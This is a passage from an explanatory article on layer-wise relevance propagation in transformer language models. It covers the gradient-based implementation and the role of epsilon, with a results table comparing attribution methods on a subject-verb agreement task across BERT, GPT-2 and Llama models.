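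Without a fraction, there is no denominator to stabilize. Arras and colleagues count this as an advantage because the value of epsilon is "kind of arbitrary" and may add noise or dampen the explanation. The method still uses a fraction at the activation functions, the ratio of output to input. For GELU and SiLU, the common choices in transformers, this ratio approaches 0.5 as the input approaches zero, so it remains stable.

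The gradient version was also 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT's layer-by-layer calculation on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model. LXT's documentation now calls the explicit implementation the "slow version".

The same study compared explanation methods on six language models. The task was to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Each of the roughly 28,500 sentences had at least one noun of the wrong number between subject and verb. The models chose correctly in 92% to 97% of cases, which suggests that they mostly relied on the subject. The researchers explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using only the sentences that the model got right. The table gives the share of sentences in which one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject:

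| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP (as in CP-LRP) | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
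| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit, a related method, divides the logit among tokens but doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. It did best on GPT-2, where AttnLRP also fell behind the simpler LRP rules, while AttnLRP did best on Llama. AttnLRP's lead in the 2024 tests therefore doesn't carry over to every model. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the ranking changes between model families.

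Gradient-times-input and the gradient version of LRP treat linear layers the same way, but on GPT-2 small gradient-times-input does no better than chance, while LRP reaches 0.738. The improvement comes entirely from LRP's rules for the nonlinear parts, and epsilon contributes nothing to it.

### Would a large epsilon help in a language model?

The gradient version computes LRP-0, which has no epsilon to absorb a fraction of the relevance or to damp messages from neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. The neuron with contributions of 5 and −5.01 sends 10 and −10.02, although its net effect is tiny. An epsilon of 0.01 would halve both messages, and an epsilon of 1 would cut them to about 0.1 in magnitude.

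Someone who wants the filter can put it back by multiplying the gradient at each linear output by the pass-through factor:

```
z = layer(a)
p = detach(abs(z) / (abs(z) + epsilon))
z_out = p * z + detach((1 - p) * z)
```

The output z_out equals z, so the model's prediction stays the same, but the gradient of z_out with respect to z is p. Relevance then follows LRP-epsilon with the correct sign, and the only denominator has a magnitude of at least epsilon. The gradient prevents division by zero, so epsilon is needed only for filtering.

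In a transformer, a large epsilon could distort the comparison between tokens. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so some relevance travels back along the addition without passing through any linear layer. Suppose an entry of the last token's vector is 4, of which 3 was already there and 1 came from other tokens through attention. If the entry's relevance is 4, the other tokens should get 1, or 25%. But if epsilon absorbs half the relevance at each of the two linear layers on the attention path, the other tokens get only 0.25, while the last token keeps 3. The other tokens' share of the remaining relevance drops to 8% in a single layer.

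Few, if any, recent papers appear to try this. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes its rules from AttnLRP and uses epsilon to keep small denominators stable. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the gradient version to a forecasting model and calls it equivalent to LRP-epsilon "up to a layer-wise rescaling". That is accurate enough when epsilon is tiny, but a large epsilon shrinks each neuron's messages by a different factor, which a single rescaling factor per layer cannot reproduce.

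There appears to be no published test of large epsilon values in a language model. Higgs and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.1 for a small ReLU network, which is weak evidence about transformers. Language models may also have less need for a large epsilon, since Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise in their language-model heatmaps. The verb task would be a good test because the subject of each sentence is known. A researcher could run it with epsilon at zero and at several multiples of each layer's typical pre-activation, and check whether the share of relevance rises for the subject or for the last token.
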